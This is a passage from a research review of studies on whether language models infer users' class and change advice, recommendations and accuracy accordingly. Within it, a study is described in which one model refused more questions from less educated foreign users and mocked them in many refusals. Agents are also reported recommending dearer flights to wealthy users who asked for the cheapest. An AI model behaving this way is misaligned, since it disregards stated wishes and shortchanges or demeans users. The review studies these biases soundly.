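Probes that work on staged conversations can fail on natural ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 13 user characteristics, including income, on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user. On new messages of the same kind, the probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 in the three models tested. On a mix of real chats and prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.43. Probes trained on that mix reached about 0.7.

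The answers treated as correct for the natural conversations came from the model itself, which answered multiple-choice questions about each user. The scores therefore measure how well a probe predicts the model's answers, which could be wrong. The result still raises doubts about the earlier research, because a probe trained on staged cues may poorly predict even the model's own answers about a real user.

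Checking a model's inferences against facts about real people requires conversations with users who described themselves. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* used PRISM for this. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, one conversation at a time and asked it to choose the user's age group, gender, education and four other characteristics. They got answers for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which here is essentially the percentage of correct answers.

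| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Always giving the most common answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. Education, the closest of the seven attributes to class, was by far its worst result, no better than random guessing. Kimi often put people in the middle level, which covers vocational training and university without a degree, while bachelor's and graduate degrees count as high. A student therefore moves from the middle level to the high one on graduating, although their messages would hardly change.

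For most of the other characteristics, comparing Kimi's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer is a slightly unfair test. Accuracy, unlike macro-F1, rewards always choosing the largest group, so Kimi might have extracted some information about age or religion and still scored lower than that strategy. But Kimi also leaned heavily towards common answers such as "male" and "white", and it never placed anyone in the oldest age group, 55 and over. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows that race inference also depends strongly on which cue is used.

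The same researchers trained probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They put all of each person's conversations in either the training data or the test data. In some of the later layers, the probes usually beat simple baselines by a small margin. With all groups included, the best macro-F1 scores were around 40 out of 100. With only two groups of equal size, such as people with a graduate degree and people who had not gone beyond secondary school, the best scores were around 70, where guessing would give 50. The activations seem to carry some information about who is writing, but far less than the role-played conversations suggested.

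Nobody has run this test for class, because PRISM has no direct measure of it. A model that can't infer a user's education might still infer their class, since a question about debt reveals more about money than about schooling.

Other features of the test may also make models look worse than they are. Kimi had to infer all seven characteristics at once, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the strongest current models might do better. Each inference came from a single conversation, while an assistant with memory can draw on months of them. PRISM's instructions also asked many contributors to discuss their values or a controversial subject, and an argument about abortion probably reveals less about class than a request for a covering letter. In earlier research cited in the paper, language models came close to human performance at inferring personal characteristics from social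 media posts, so they can make such inferences when the text reveals enough.

Models that write role-played conversations are instructed to reveal a characteristic of the user, such as class, so they probably include several signs that point the same way. A real person wants a recipe or a corrected email, and any sign of class appears by accident. The signs can also conflict, as when a well-paid lawyer asks for the cheapest flight. Real users of the same class also differ from one another far more than imaginary users based on how one or two models portray that class.

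### Whether models pick up the style of different classes

A model that could recognize class from writing might also imitate how people of that class write. Bassignana and colleagues tested this with the Reddit posts and YouTube captions described in the previous section. They asked GPT-5 and three open-weight models to complete each text from its first 25 words, then compared the completions with the originals using the same 94 features of language.

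The models adapted only a little. Their continuations of posts from lower-status communities contained more pronouns and adverbs, as the originals did, but for many other features the models failed to reproduce the difference or reversed it. Asking them to match the style of the opening made little difference. Giving Gemma longer openings, of up to 80 words, also changed little, although with 80 words it came closer to the upper-status style than to the lower-status one.

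The differences grew when the prompt named the writer's status, and often became caricatures. For the lower-status group, all four models used shorter words than the real writers did, and for the upper-status group they used longer ones. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for the upper group, although the real upper-status posts were shorter. The models had evidently learned ideas about how people of each class write, but 25 words from a real person were rarely enough to elicit them.

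The experiment is only indirect evidence about whether models infer a writer's class. A model that continues an informal post informally may be copying its pronouns without representing class at all. Conversely, a model could recognize the writer's class and still answer in its usual style. Finishing someone's post is also a different task from answering their question.

### Why answers can differ without any inference

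*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studied how a model's activations relate to its recommendations. The researchers used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations that were alike except that one contained hints of the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In the conditions where the hints changed the recommendations most, pairs with larger differences in activations usually had larger changes in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the difference from the activations could also reduce the change in recommendations.

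Yan and colleagues did not test class. Their method would also have trouble distinguishing an inference about the user from a response to the subject, because the difference in activations includes everything that differs between the two conversations. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, a celebration of African American culture, and the model then recommends more films about Black Americans, it may have inferred the user's race or stayed on a subject the user brought up.

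A detail that signals a user's class can also be relevant to their request. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". The job title signals high status, but it also shows the user's field, which advice on a business plan should take into account. Someone in a much less senior job at the same firm might get similar advice because they work in the same field.

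A model's suggestions can differ by class even if the model infers nothing about class. Suppose that 30% of upper-class users and 10% of lower-class users have a conversation about hotels in their history, and that such a conversation raises the model's salary suggestion by $1,000 for any user. The average suggestion then rises by $300 for the upper class and $100 for the lower class, a gap of $200. A probe for class could find nothing in this model's activations beyond the mention of hotels. Researchers have proposed steering models away from assumptions about class as one remedy, but this might not close the gap, since the model made no such assumption.

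## What models do differently when the context signals wealth or poverty

Researchers can separate the effect of class from that of the topics and wording that go with it by inventing users who differ only in signs of wealth or schooling and having them all make the same request. If the answers differ on average, the signs of class caused the difference. This kind of experiment doesn't measure how often equally clear signs appear in ordinary chats.

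These experiments go further than studies of word associations. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi, 2024) found that older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 associate some demographic groups with wealth or poverty, but a model with such associations could still give rich and poor users the same advice.

### Dearer flights for wealthier users

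In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal agents, which can search databases and look up information about the user before recommending something. The agents helped choose a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan in Colorado and a doctoral programme in computer science. Each choice had a fixed list of 200 options at fixed prices, and the flights cost between $91 and $883.

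The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex. Each had one of two values for five attributes (finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood), and the 32 users covered every combination. Every wealthy user therefore had a poor counterpart who matched on the other four attributes. In real life, wealthy people also tend to have better jobs and live in richer areas, so it would be hard to tell whether a model was responding to wealth, job or neighbourhood.

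Every user made four kinds of request. For flights, they asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. They gave one of five reasons that revealed nothing about money, such as "I need to make a decision soon". The agent had to return five options, and the researchers recorded the average price of the five. Their measure of the gap is simple:

gap = average price for the 16 wealthy users − average price for the 16 poor users

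The researchers checked whether a gap could be due to chance by pairing each wealthy user with the poor user who matched on the other four attributes, which gave 16 differences in price. If wealth had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they could compare the actual average with the averages from all 65,536 possible combinations of plus and minus signs.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for every kind of purchase with enough valid data. The researchers left out five results because some Gemini models often invented options not on the list. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps overall, at $198 for flights, $284 a month for insurance and $3,467 a year for doctoral programmes. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92, $122 and $763. These figures average over all four kinds of request, including those with a price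 limit, which left little room for a difference, so the gap was probably larger for someone who simply asked for a flight.

Wealthier users got higher-ranked universities, better cabins, more direct flights and insurance with lower deductibles, while poorer users got cheaper tickets and fully funded programmes. For flights and insurance, prices changed more for wealthy users than for poor ones. For wealthy users, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost $85 more than those recommended by agents that knew nothing about the user. For poor users, the flights cost $51 less. Insurance prices changed by $172 a month for wealthy users and $14 for poor ones, and the $14 change could easily be due to chance. Agents seem to treat unknown users much like poor ones, at least when choosing insurance.

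Models that had the information did not always use it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, yet its gap for flights was only $13. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of trials and had a gap of $138.

### When the agent has only emails

Users rarely give an assistant a summary of their finances. In another version of the experiment, the agents could read only an inbox of ten invented emails, two for each attribute. Rich and poor users had emails with the same subject lines but different contents. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one.

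These are the gaps in average flight price for three of the models:

| What the agent could use | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profile it could look up | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| The whole profile, placed in its instructions | $153 | $136 | $249 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Subject lines and two emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |

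With the full inbox, the gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile. Subject lines alone produced no gap, so the agents must have inferred something about wealth from the emails themselves. Of these conditions, placing the profile in the instructions is the closest to an assistant's stored memory, because the agent receives the information whether or not it looks for it. This placement widened the gap for GPT-5 and Gemini but narrowed it for Claude.

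Oddly, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini all had a much larger gap with two emails than with ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent limited to two emails chooses the financial ones, as Gemini did in 97% of trials, and that further reading dilutes the evidence. The experiment's design probably adds to this dilution. The researchers combined the five attributes in every possible way, so a user with $847,000 in capital gains might also have an email about avoiding eviction. Only one of the 16 wealthy users had an inbox in which all five attributes pointed the same way. A real person's emails would usually be more consistent, which could make the gap larger, but they would also include thousands of irrelevant messages.

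### Useful tailoring and unwanted steering

A gap in price can result from useful tailoring, where the answer changes because of something the user wants the assistant to take into account. If a user mentions a budget of $200, the assistant should leave out more expensive flights, and the user should not have to repeat the budget every time. Steering is unwanted when the assistant overrides a wish the user has stated or changes the facts. An assistant asked to find the cheapest flight should do so whoever the user is, and the correct answer to a chemistry question does not depend on whether the user went to university.

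Many cases fall between these. A wealthy user who asks for "a flight" may well prefer a direct one in a better cabin, and might be pleased to get it without asking. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the more expensive recommendations left anyone worse off. But they object to how the agent got its information, arguing that someone with a pension email in their inbox has not agreed to let the agent use it to choose a flight. This is a reasonable privacy objection, but it would apply equally if the agent had used the email to find the user a bargain.

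The requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test. For these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights costing $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of only $21 and $20. Claude, which had the largest gaps overall, therefore came close to treating rich and poor users alike once they had said what they wanted. (One passage of the paper describes the $208 as the excess over the cheapest option, but it is the difference between rich and poor users.)

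Even the small gaps are hard to justify as tailoring, although the measure makes them difficult to interpret. The agent had to suggest five flights, and a list that starts with the cheapest could still include a more comfortable alternative. If four of the five flights were the same for both users and the fifth cost $100 more for the wealthy one, the gap would be only $20, a minor nuisance. An average of $336 is more serious, given that the list of flights starts at $91 and the agents rarely mentioned weighing cost against anything else.

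The researchers suspect that models treat "cheapest" as relative to the user's wealth. Consistent with this, a numerical limit worked better than the word. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Universities and family money

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, looked at a purchase with larger consequences. They asked three small open-weight models to recommend master's programmes to 360 invented students, who differed in gender, nationality and whether they had a "high-class", "moderate-class" or "low-class" financial background. Each student wanted three universities "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The researchers scored a university's prestige from its place in the QS World University Rankings:

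reputation = (1,200 − rank) / 1,199

The top university scores 1, and one ranked 1,200th or lower, or not ranked at all, scores 0. These are the average scores:

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

For Mistral, the score for low-class students was 41% lower than for high-class ones, roughly the difference between a university ranked 44th and one ranked 514th. The gap was about 12% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

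Shailya and colleagues also scored how accessible each university was, but the score can't be used to compare classes. It falls as e^(−λd), where d is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's, and the researchers chose a larger λ for poorer students. As a result, a university 5,000 km away scores 0.61 for a high-class student and 0.007 for a low-class one. Low-class students still had slightly higher average scores, so the models must have recommended universities closer to home for them.

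Some of this may be useful, since studying abroad is expensive and a student who mentions having little money probably wants the model to take that into account. But the students asked about their chances of acceptance, and a low family income is a poor reason to expect a rejection. The recommendations were not always cheap. When the prompt gave only the student's class, Gemma's most common suggestion was Boston University, which charges high private fees, for low-class students and Oxford for high-class students. Steering someone away from prestigious universities without saving them money is hard to defend as tailoring. A fairer test would include the students' grades and budgets, which the basic prompt left out.

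Models can favour poorer people when they decide university admissions rather than advise applicants. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models by having them accept or reject invented applicants to 60 American colleges. The 30,000 profiles included grades, test scores, activities and four signs of class: whether the applicant qualified for an application fee waiver, whether they would be the first in their family to go to college, their postcode, and whether their school was public or private. Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone, so the main results come from the other three models.

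After adjusting for academic performance, the researchers found that a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87, depending on the model. Odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so an applicant with a 20% chance of admission would have about a 32% chance with the smallest increase and about 59% with the largest. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect.

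Postcode and school type had much smaller effects, in the opposite direction. Moving up one quintile in area income raised an applicant's odds of admission by only 3% to 8%, and private schools gave a slight advantage. When the models had to explain their decisions, 67% of the explanations mentioned first-generation status and only 5% mentioned postcode. Nghiem and colleagues state in their abstract that asking for explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but their odds ratios for fee waivers and first-generation status generally moved closer to 1, indicating a weaker preference.

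The applicants were not the models' users, so the distinction between tailoring and steering does not settle whether these decisions were good. Many colleges deliberately consider hardship, though the models sometimes rejected strong applicants who had none. The results are still relevant to chatbots because they show that a sign of poverty can help a person in one task and count against them in another, so there is no general "bias against the poor" to measure. They also suggest that models respond far more to explicit statements of hardship than to indirect evidence such as a postcode, and ordinary conversations contain mostly indirect evidence.

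### Guesses about money in India

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o giving financial advice to invented people in India. The descriptions of these people varied by gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence, but never included how much money they had. The model had to estimate their wealth, income and savings, both now and after following its advice.

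GPT-4o's wealth estimates rose steeply with education. In the set of profiles without caste or district, it put average wealth at about 52,000 rupees for people described as uneducated and about 332,000 for people with a PhD. It estimated that following the advice would raise these averages to about 80,000 and 424,000. The PhD group would gain more than three times as many rupees, but its wealth would grow by only 28%, compared with 53% for the uneducated group, so either group could be described as getting the better advice.

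Caste and class are separate but related hierarchies in India. Total resources after the advice were lower for people in three official caste categories than for those in the "General" category, by about 73,000 rupees for Other Backward Classes, 114,000 for Scheduled Castes and 113,000 for Scheduled Tribes. When caste was not stated, the estimates were close to those for the General category. GPT-4o therefore treated people as relatively privileged by default, whereas the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* treated an unknown user more like a poor one.

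People with little schooling have less money on average, so it is not obviously wrong to guess that a particular person with little schooling does too. Mahajan also found that the estimates for districts rose and fell with real economic data. The guess becomes harmful if it replaces a question. A human adviser would ask about a client's savings before recommending anything, and a client who had already stated them would have good reason to object if the advice still depended on caste. The audit did not test cases where users stated their savings, so it is better evidence about GPT-4o's default guesses than about whether those guesses override information users provide.

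GPT-4o estimated men's total resources before the advice to be 60% higher than women's on average, but the medians differed by only 8% (27,000 and 25,000 rupees). A minority of very high estimates must have produced most of the average gap. When the profiles included a district, the average gap shrank from 60% to 2.5% before the advice and from 47% to 7.9% after it. Mahajan concludes that the model relies less on gender when it is given a person's location. But the profiles with districts appear to have included only people aged 25 or under, while those without districts included people up to 70. Average estimated wealth was under 5,000 rupees at 18 and about 699,000 at 70, and the gender gap grew with age. Leaving out older people could therefore have shrunk the gap even if the districts had no effect on the estimates.

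### Questions with one right answer

When a question has a correct answer, any loss of accuracy for one class of user is unwanted. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested three models from early 2024, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with a short biography of the user before each one. The questions included 1,000 from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

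In the part of the study that best isolates education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and other details and very similar wording, so that only the level of education differed. They did this for an American and an Iranian user. These are the percentages of science questions that the models answered correctly:

| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
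|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant effect of education. Claude did, but the size of the effect depended heavily on nationality. Its accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated American than for the more educated one, while the same gap between the Iranians was 25.5 points. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and among the Americans it did better for the less educated user. On TruthfulQA, Claude again lost far more accuracy for the less educated Iranian than for the less educated American, and GPT-4 again showed no significant difference.

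Claude's refusals followed the same pattern. Averaged over all the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The rate for less educated Americans was 3.0%, so low education alone did not make Claude refuse more often. The researchers also found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

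In another of the study's comparisons, Llama answered about 90% of the science questions correctly with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, and about 75% with generated biographies of less educated people. Because real people had written one set of biographies and GPT-4 the other, this gap can't be attributed to education alone. In the matched pairs, Llama's lower accuracy for less educated people disappeared for Americans and remained only for Iranians.

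Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether a user's profile changes how well a model understands other people's emotions. They gave 15 models a standard test with questions such as what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The correct answer, joy, should not depend on who is asking. The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because too many human judges thought the answer might vary with a person's background. They then stored either an advantaged or a disadvantaged profile in the model's instructions.

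Six models scored significantly higher with profiles of advantaged users than with profiles of disadvantaged users. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 81.6% versus 76.6%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.0% versus 70.8%. Only Qwen2.5 7B scored significantly higher for disadvantaged users, with 65.6% versus 58.7% for advantaged users.

These differences are unwanted, but they can't be attributed to class alone, because the profiles combined demographics, family, social connections and possessions. In one pair, the advantaged user is a white male historian with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and a restored Georgian townhouse. The disadvantaged user is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for library loans. A model that does worse for the second user may be responding to race, gender, money or any combination of them.

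Fang and colleagues ran supplementary tests that come closer to isolating class. They added a statement about either income or education to ten profiles, then tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS 20B. They compared incomes between $15,000 and $200,000 separately with higher and lower incomes, and compared people with at least a bachelor's degree with people who had dropped out of high school. None of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.12.

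This result counts against a strong effect of income or education but does not rule one out. Only one of the three models, Llama 4 Maverick, had shown a gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users in the main test, so there was little reason to expect one from the others. The researchers did not compare the highest incomes directly with the lowest. They also published test statistics without the accuracy for each group, so it is impossible to tell how large a difference the study could have missed. For Maverick, either the original gap came mostly from something other than income and schooling, or one added sentence has less effect than a life story.

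### From invented users to ordinary chats

Nearly all of these experiments use much blunter signs of class than people leave in their chats. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored memories change a model's reasoning, includes memories such as "I am wealthy" and "I am poor", which few people would type to a chatbot. The users in *Et Tu, Brute?* are all either wealthy or in financial trouble, while most real users are somewhere in between. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that using only these extremes may exaggerate the effect.

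Stating one's class in a request also gives the model a reason to use it. Someone who writes "I have a low-class financial background, recommend three universities" presumably mentions money because it matters to the choice. A remark about an overdue bill in a conversation from last month doesn't imply that money matters to the current request, so a model might reasonably ignore it. Experiments with stated class could therefore overestimate how much class affects responses after ordinary conversations.

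Studies that use one-paragraph biographies could also miss some effects, because these biographies lack the conversation topics, the writing habits built up over months and the earlier model answers that could shift later answers in either direction. Fang and colleagues found a hint that such influences can be strong. When they placed unrelated real conversations before the questions about emotions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69% to 44%, a far larger change than any difference between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles in the study. Class differences in the length of conversation histories could therefore affect accuracy too.

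## Answers after real conversations: group gaps and what predicts them

Experiments with invented users can show that a model responds to signs of wealth, but the researchers decide how strong those signs are. Two teams have instead taken conversations between real people and chatbots, added a question about a salary, a symptom, a legal right, a benefit or a political controversy, and compared the answers across demographic groups. Neither team had data on class. The two teams found gaps of similar size between groups but disagree about how much the gaps matter and what causes them.

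### The same questions after 8,011 conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) introduces the Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark, which gives each model 534 questions: 132 political, 102 medical and 100 in each of the other three areas. In the medical questions, the user names a symptom, says how long they have had it and asks, for instance, whether to see a doctor. A physician checked that the right answers don't depend on the patient's demographics. Each of 50 American benefits appears in two questions, one where the user qualifies and one where they don't. In the salary questions, the user gives the job, employer, city, education and experience, and asks for a single dollar figure.

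Kearney and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B by putting each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations before every question, which made about 4.3 million prompts per model. Each prompt contained the whole conversation, including the earlier chatbot's replies, followed by the question as the user's next message. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" for yes-or-no questions, and the figure it produced for salaries when it always chose the most likely next token. The wording of each question stayed the same, so any difference in the answers to it had to come from the conversation before it.

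This setup is closer to real use than a one-line biography, but it is still artificial. A conversation about abortion may be followed immediately by a request for salary advice. Real users would also phrase the final question in their own words, which could give the model more information about them.

### Sensitivity and bias scores

Kearney and colleagues compared the answers using mixed models, a type of regression for data in which some observations are related. Most PRISM participants had several conversations, and two conversations by one person are likely to be more alike than two by different people. A mixed model estimates the average difference between groups (a "fixed effect") while allowing each person their own typical level (a "random effect"). The researchers also included a random effect for the chatbot the person had originally talked to.

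They calculated two scores from these models. The sensitivity score is the percentage of questions on which the answers for a group differ significantly (p < 0.05) from those for a reference group, such as men or white users. The bias score is the average signed difference across all the questions in one area, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model is more likely to send women than men to the doctor for half of the symptoms and less likely for the other half, its sensitivity to gender could be 100% while its bias is zero.

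Even if a group made no difference, its sensitivity score would be about 5% on average, because that share of questions would pass the threshold by chance. The questions also share the same conversations, so a coincidence in who talked about what can affect many of them at once. A score of 50% is far above 5%, but the questions that pass are not independent confirmations of a group difference. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues also chose the versions that each model was least certain about, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

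### Who got different answers

In some areas, answers differed significantly between Black and white users, and between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Age, religion and region had similarly large effects. The figure for non-binary users was around 10% to 20%, but PRISM has very few non-binary participants, which makes differences harder to detect.

The average differences did not consistently favour one group:

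| Questions | Compared with white users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Lower figures for other ethnic groups | Higher figures for women from Llama and for non-binary users from Qwen |
| Medical | Most other groups more often told to seek help; people of mixed ethnicity less often | Non-binary users less often told to seek help by Qwen |
| Legal | Qwen's answers more favourable to Black users and less favourable to people of mixed ethnicity | Llama's answers more favourable to women and non-binary users |
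| Benefits | Less consistent than for gender | Women and non-binary users less often told they qualify |
| Political | More liberal answers for Hispanic users, more conservative ones for Black users | More liberal answers for women and non-binary users |

The largest salary gap by gender or ethnicity was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, most gaps by gender and ethnicity were within about 0.1 in log odds. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%.

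The two models tended to favour the same groups in medical and political answers, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.81 between their bias scores. For legal questions, the correlation was −0.52, so a group that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other. This weakens the case that both models recognize a group and apply the same stereotype to it. However, the legal questions named different cities for each model, which may explain some of the disagreement.

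Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences to the models inferring people's identity from how they write. They did not test this explanation or analyse which features of the conversations mattered, and they acknowledge that some participants may have stated their identity outright. "The way you talk" in their title therefore covers what people talked about as well as how they wrote.

### What the race and gender comparisons leave uncontrolled

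Kearney and colleagues adjusted their gender comparison for age, ethnicity and conversation type, and their ethnicity comparison for age, gender and conversation type. They did not adjust either comparison for education or topic.

Conversation type is a poor substitute for topic. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants chose their own subject within each type, so a values conversation could be about religion or about looking for a job, and adjusting for type treats these as the same. Kirk and colleagues found that identity was still somewhat associated with topic after they adjusted for conversation type. Of the relationships they tested, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people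 from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For example, one small cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

PRISM doesn't record income, but it does record education and employment status, so Kearney and colleagues could have included those in their regression. The random effect for each person stops the regression from treating six conversations by one person as if six people had written them, but it doesn't adjust for socioeconomic differences between groups. If one group is poorer on average, the effect of that poverty remains in the difference between the groups.

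The bias models omit even this random effect, which the researchers dropped because it appeared to explain almost nothing and often prevented the calculation from finishing. The salary comparison for each model uses about 800,000 answers from only 1,396 people. If a conversation that raises one salary suggestion tends to raise the other 99 as well, those answers contain much less independent evidence than 800,000 unrelated answers would, and the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

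For race, geography is probably a bigger problem than any of these. Most of PRISM's Black participants are from Africa, and most of its African participants are Black. Comparing Black and white users therefore largely means comparing people in Africa with people in Europe and the Americas, who face different wages, prices and public debates. Kearney and colleagues could not separate ethnicity from region, so they left ethnicity out when they compared regions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used only conversations with people in the United States and found almost identical answers for Black and white users. This fits the geographic explanation, but the paper also used different models and far fewer conversations.

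### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* measured how large the gaps were. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B on 50 random questions from each area of the benchmark, asked after the PRISM conversations and after 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset. They averaged the answers in each area for each conversation, then averaged those results across each person's conversations.

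Of 240 comparisons (three models, five areas and 16 combinations of dataset and demographic characteristic), 108 showed significant differences between groups after a correction for the number of tests. Differences were clearest for region, religion and ethnicity, and smallest for political leaning and education.

The gaps were small. Where a salary gap was significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and by $571 at most. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points for legal questions to 2.5 percentage points for benefits. So the two groups furthest apart typically got different answers to fewer than 1.5 questions in 50, and never to more than 2.5 questions in 50.

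Answers varied far more between individual conversation histories than between groups. From one history to another, the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 and the share of "yes" answers by as much as 50 percentage points. Having a history also mattered more than which group it came from, since the groups' averages were closer to each other than to the model's answer with no history.

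Stating a user's gender can shift answers by much more than these gaps. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), telling a model that the user was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average, nearly seven times the typical gap of $360. The questions and models differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The direction also differed, because Llama 3 70B recommended slightly higher salaries to women after their real conversations. It therefore seems unlikely that a woman's history affected the model in the same way as the words "I am a woman" would.

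### Significant and small

Much of the contrast between the two teams' results, "over half of the questions" and "1.5 answers in 50", comes from what they counted. Suppose a history raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 62%. With enough conversations, Kearney and colleagues would detect this and count the question as sensitive. The other team recorded only the model's likeliest answer, so they would count no change, because "yes" is likeliest in both cases. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so two more people in every hundred might be told "yes". Both ways of measuring are reasonable, but a high sensitivity score doesn't mean that most people in the group get different answers.

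For salaries, both teams recorded actual figures, and their results are similar: just over $400 at most for gender and ethnicity in one study, and $360 on average between the most different groups in the other. A gap of this size is easy to detect in a large sample. Suppose the figures for individuals vary with a standard deviation of $1,500, which is roughly what Gemma's answers imply, and two groups of 500 people differ by $360 on average. The standard error of the gap is

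1,500 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ $95

The gap is almost four times its standard error, so it would be highly statistically significant. But if you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the favoured group would get the higher figure only about 57% of the time.

Kearney and colleagues warn that such biases could widen wage gaps and lead to unequal medical care. That is a fair concern for a company with a very large number of users. If a million people ask whether to see a doctor, a difference of one percentage point changes the advice for 10,000 of them. But for one person negotiating a salary of $80,000, a $360 difference is less than half of one per cent of the total, and rounding to the nearest thousand could remove it. That person has more reason to worry about the other content of the chat.

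The teams' findings on age contradict each other. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower salary recommendations, whereas *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found slightly lower ones for younger users. Both used PRISM, but they tested different models, and only Kearney and colleagues adjusted for gender, ethnicity and conversation type. Each result may therefore be correct for its own models and method, but neither supports a general claim that chatbots recommend lower salaries to older or younger users.

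### What predicts the answers

If a person's group explains so little, something else must account for differences of thousands of dollars. To find it, the researchers behind *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* described every conversation by its topic, the user's demographics and a long list of language features, such as emotions, politeness, readability, length and how concrete the words were. They measured the language features separately for the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. They then used a method called ElasticNet to predict the average answer after each conversation. It chooses a weight β for each feature so as to minimize

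loss = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₁Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂Σβⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the actual average after conversation i, such as the average recommended salary, and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The first term is large when the predictions are poor. The second pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The third keeps weights small and tends to spread them across correlated features. The researchers chose λ₁ and λ₂ by testing predictions on people whose conversations they had not used to fit the regression.

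Topic was generally the best predictor. It always had the largest weights in the Community Alignment Dataset, where the researchers treated each preset opening prompt as a topic. For Llama's salary recommendations in that dataset, the full set of features explained 77.5% of the variation. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and conversations about budget travel or looking for a job led to lower ones.

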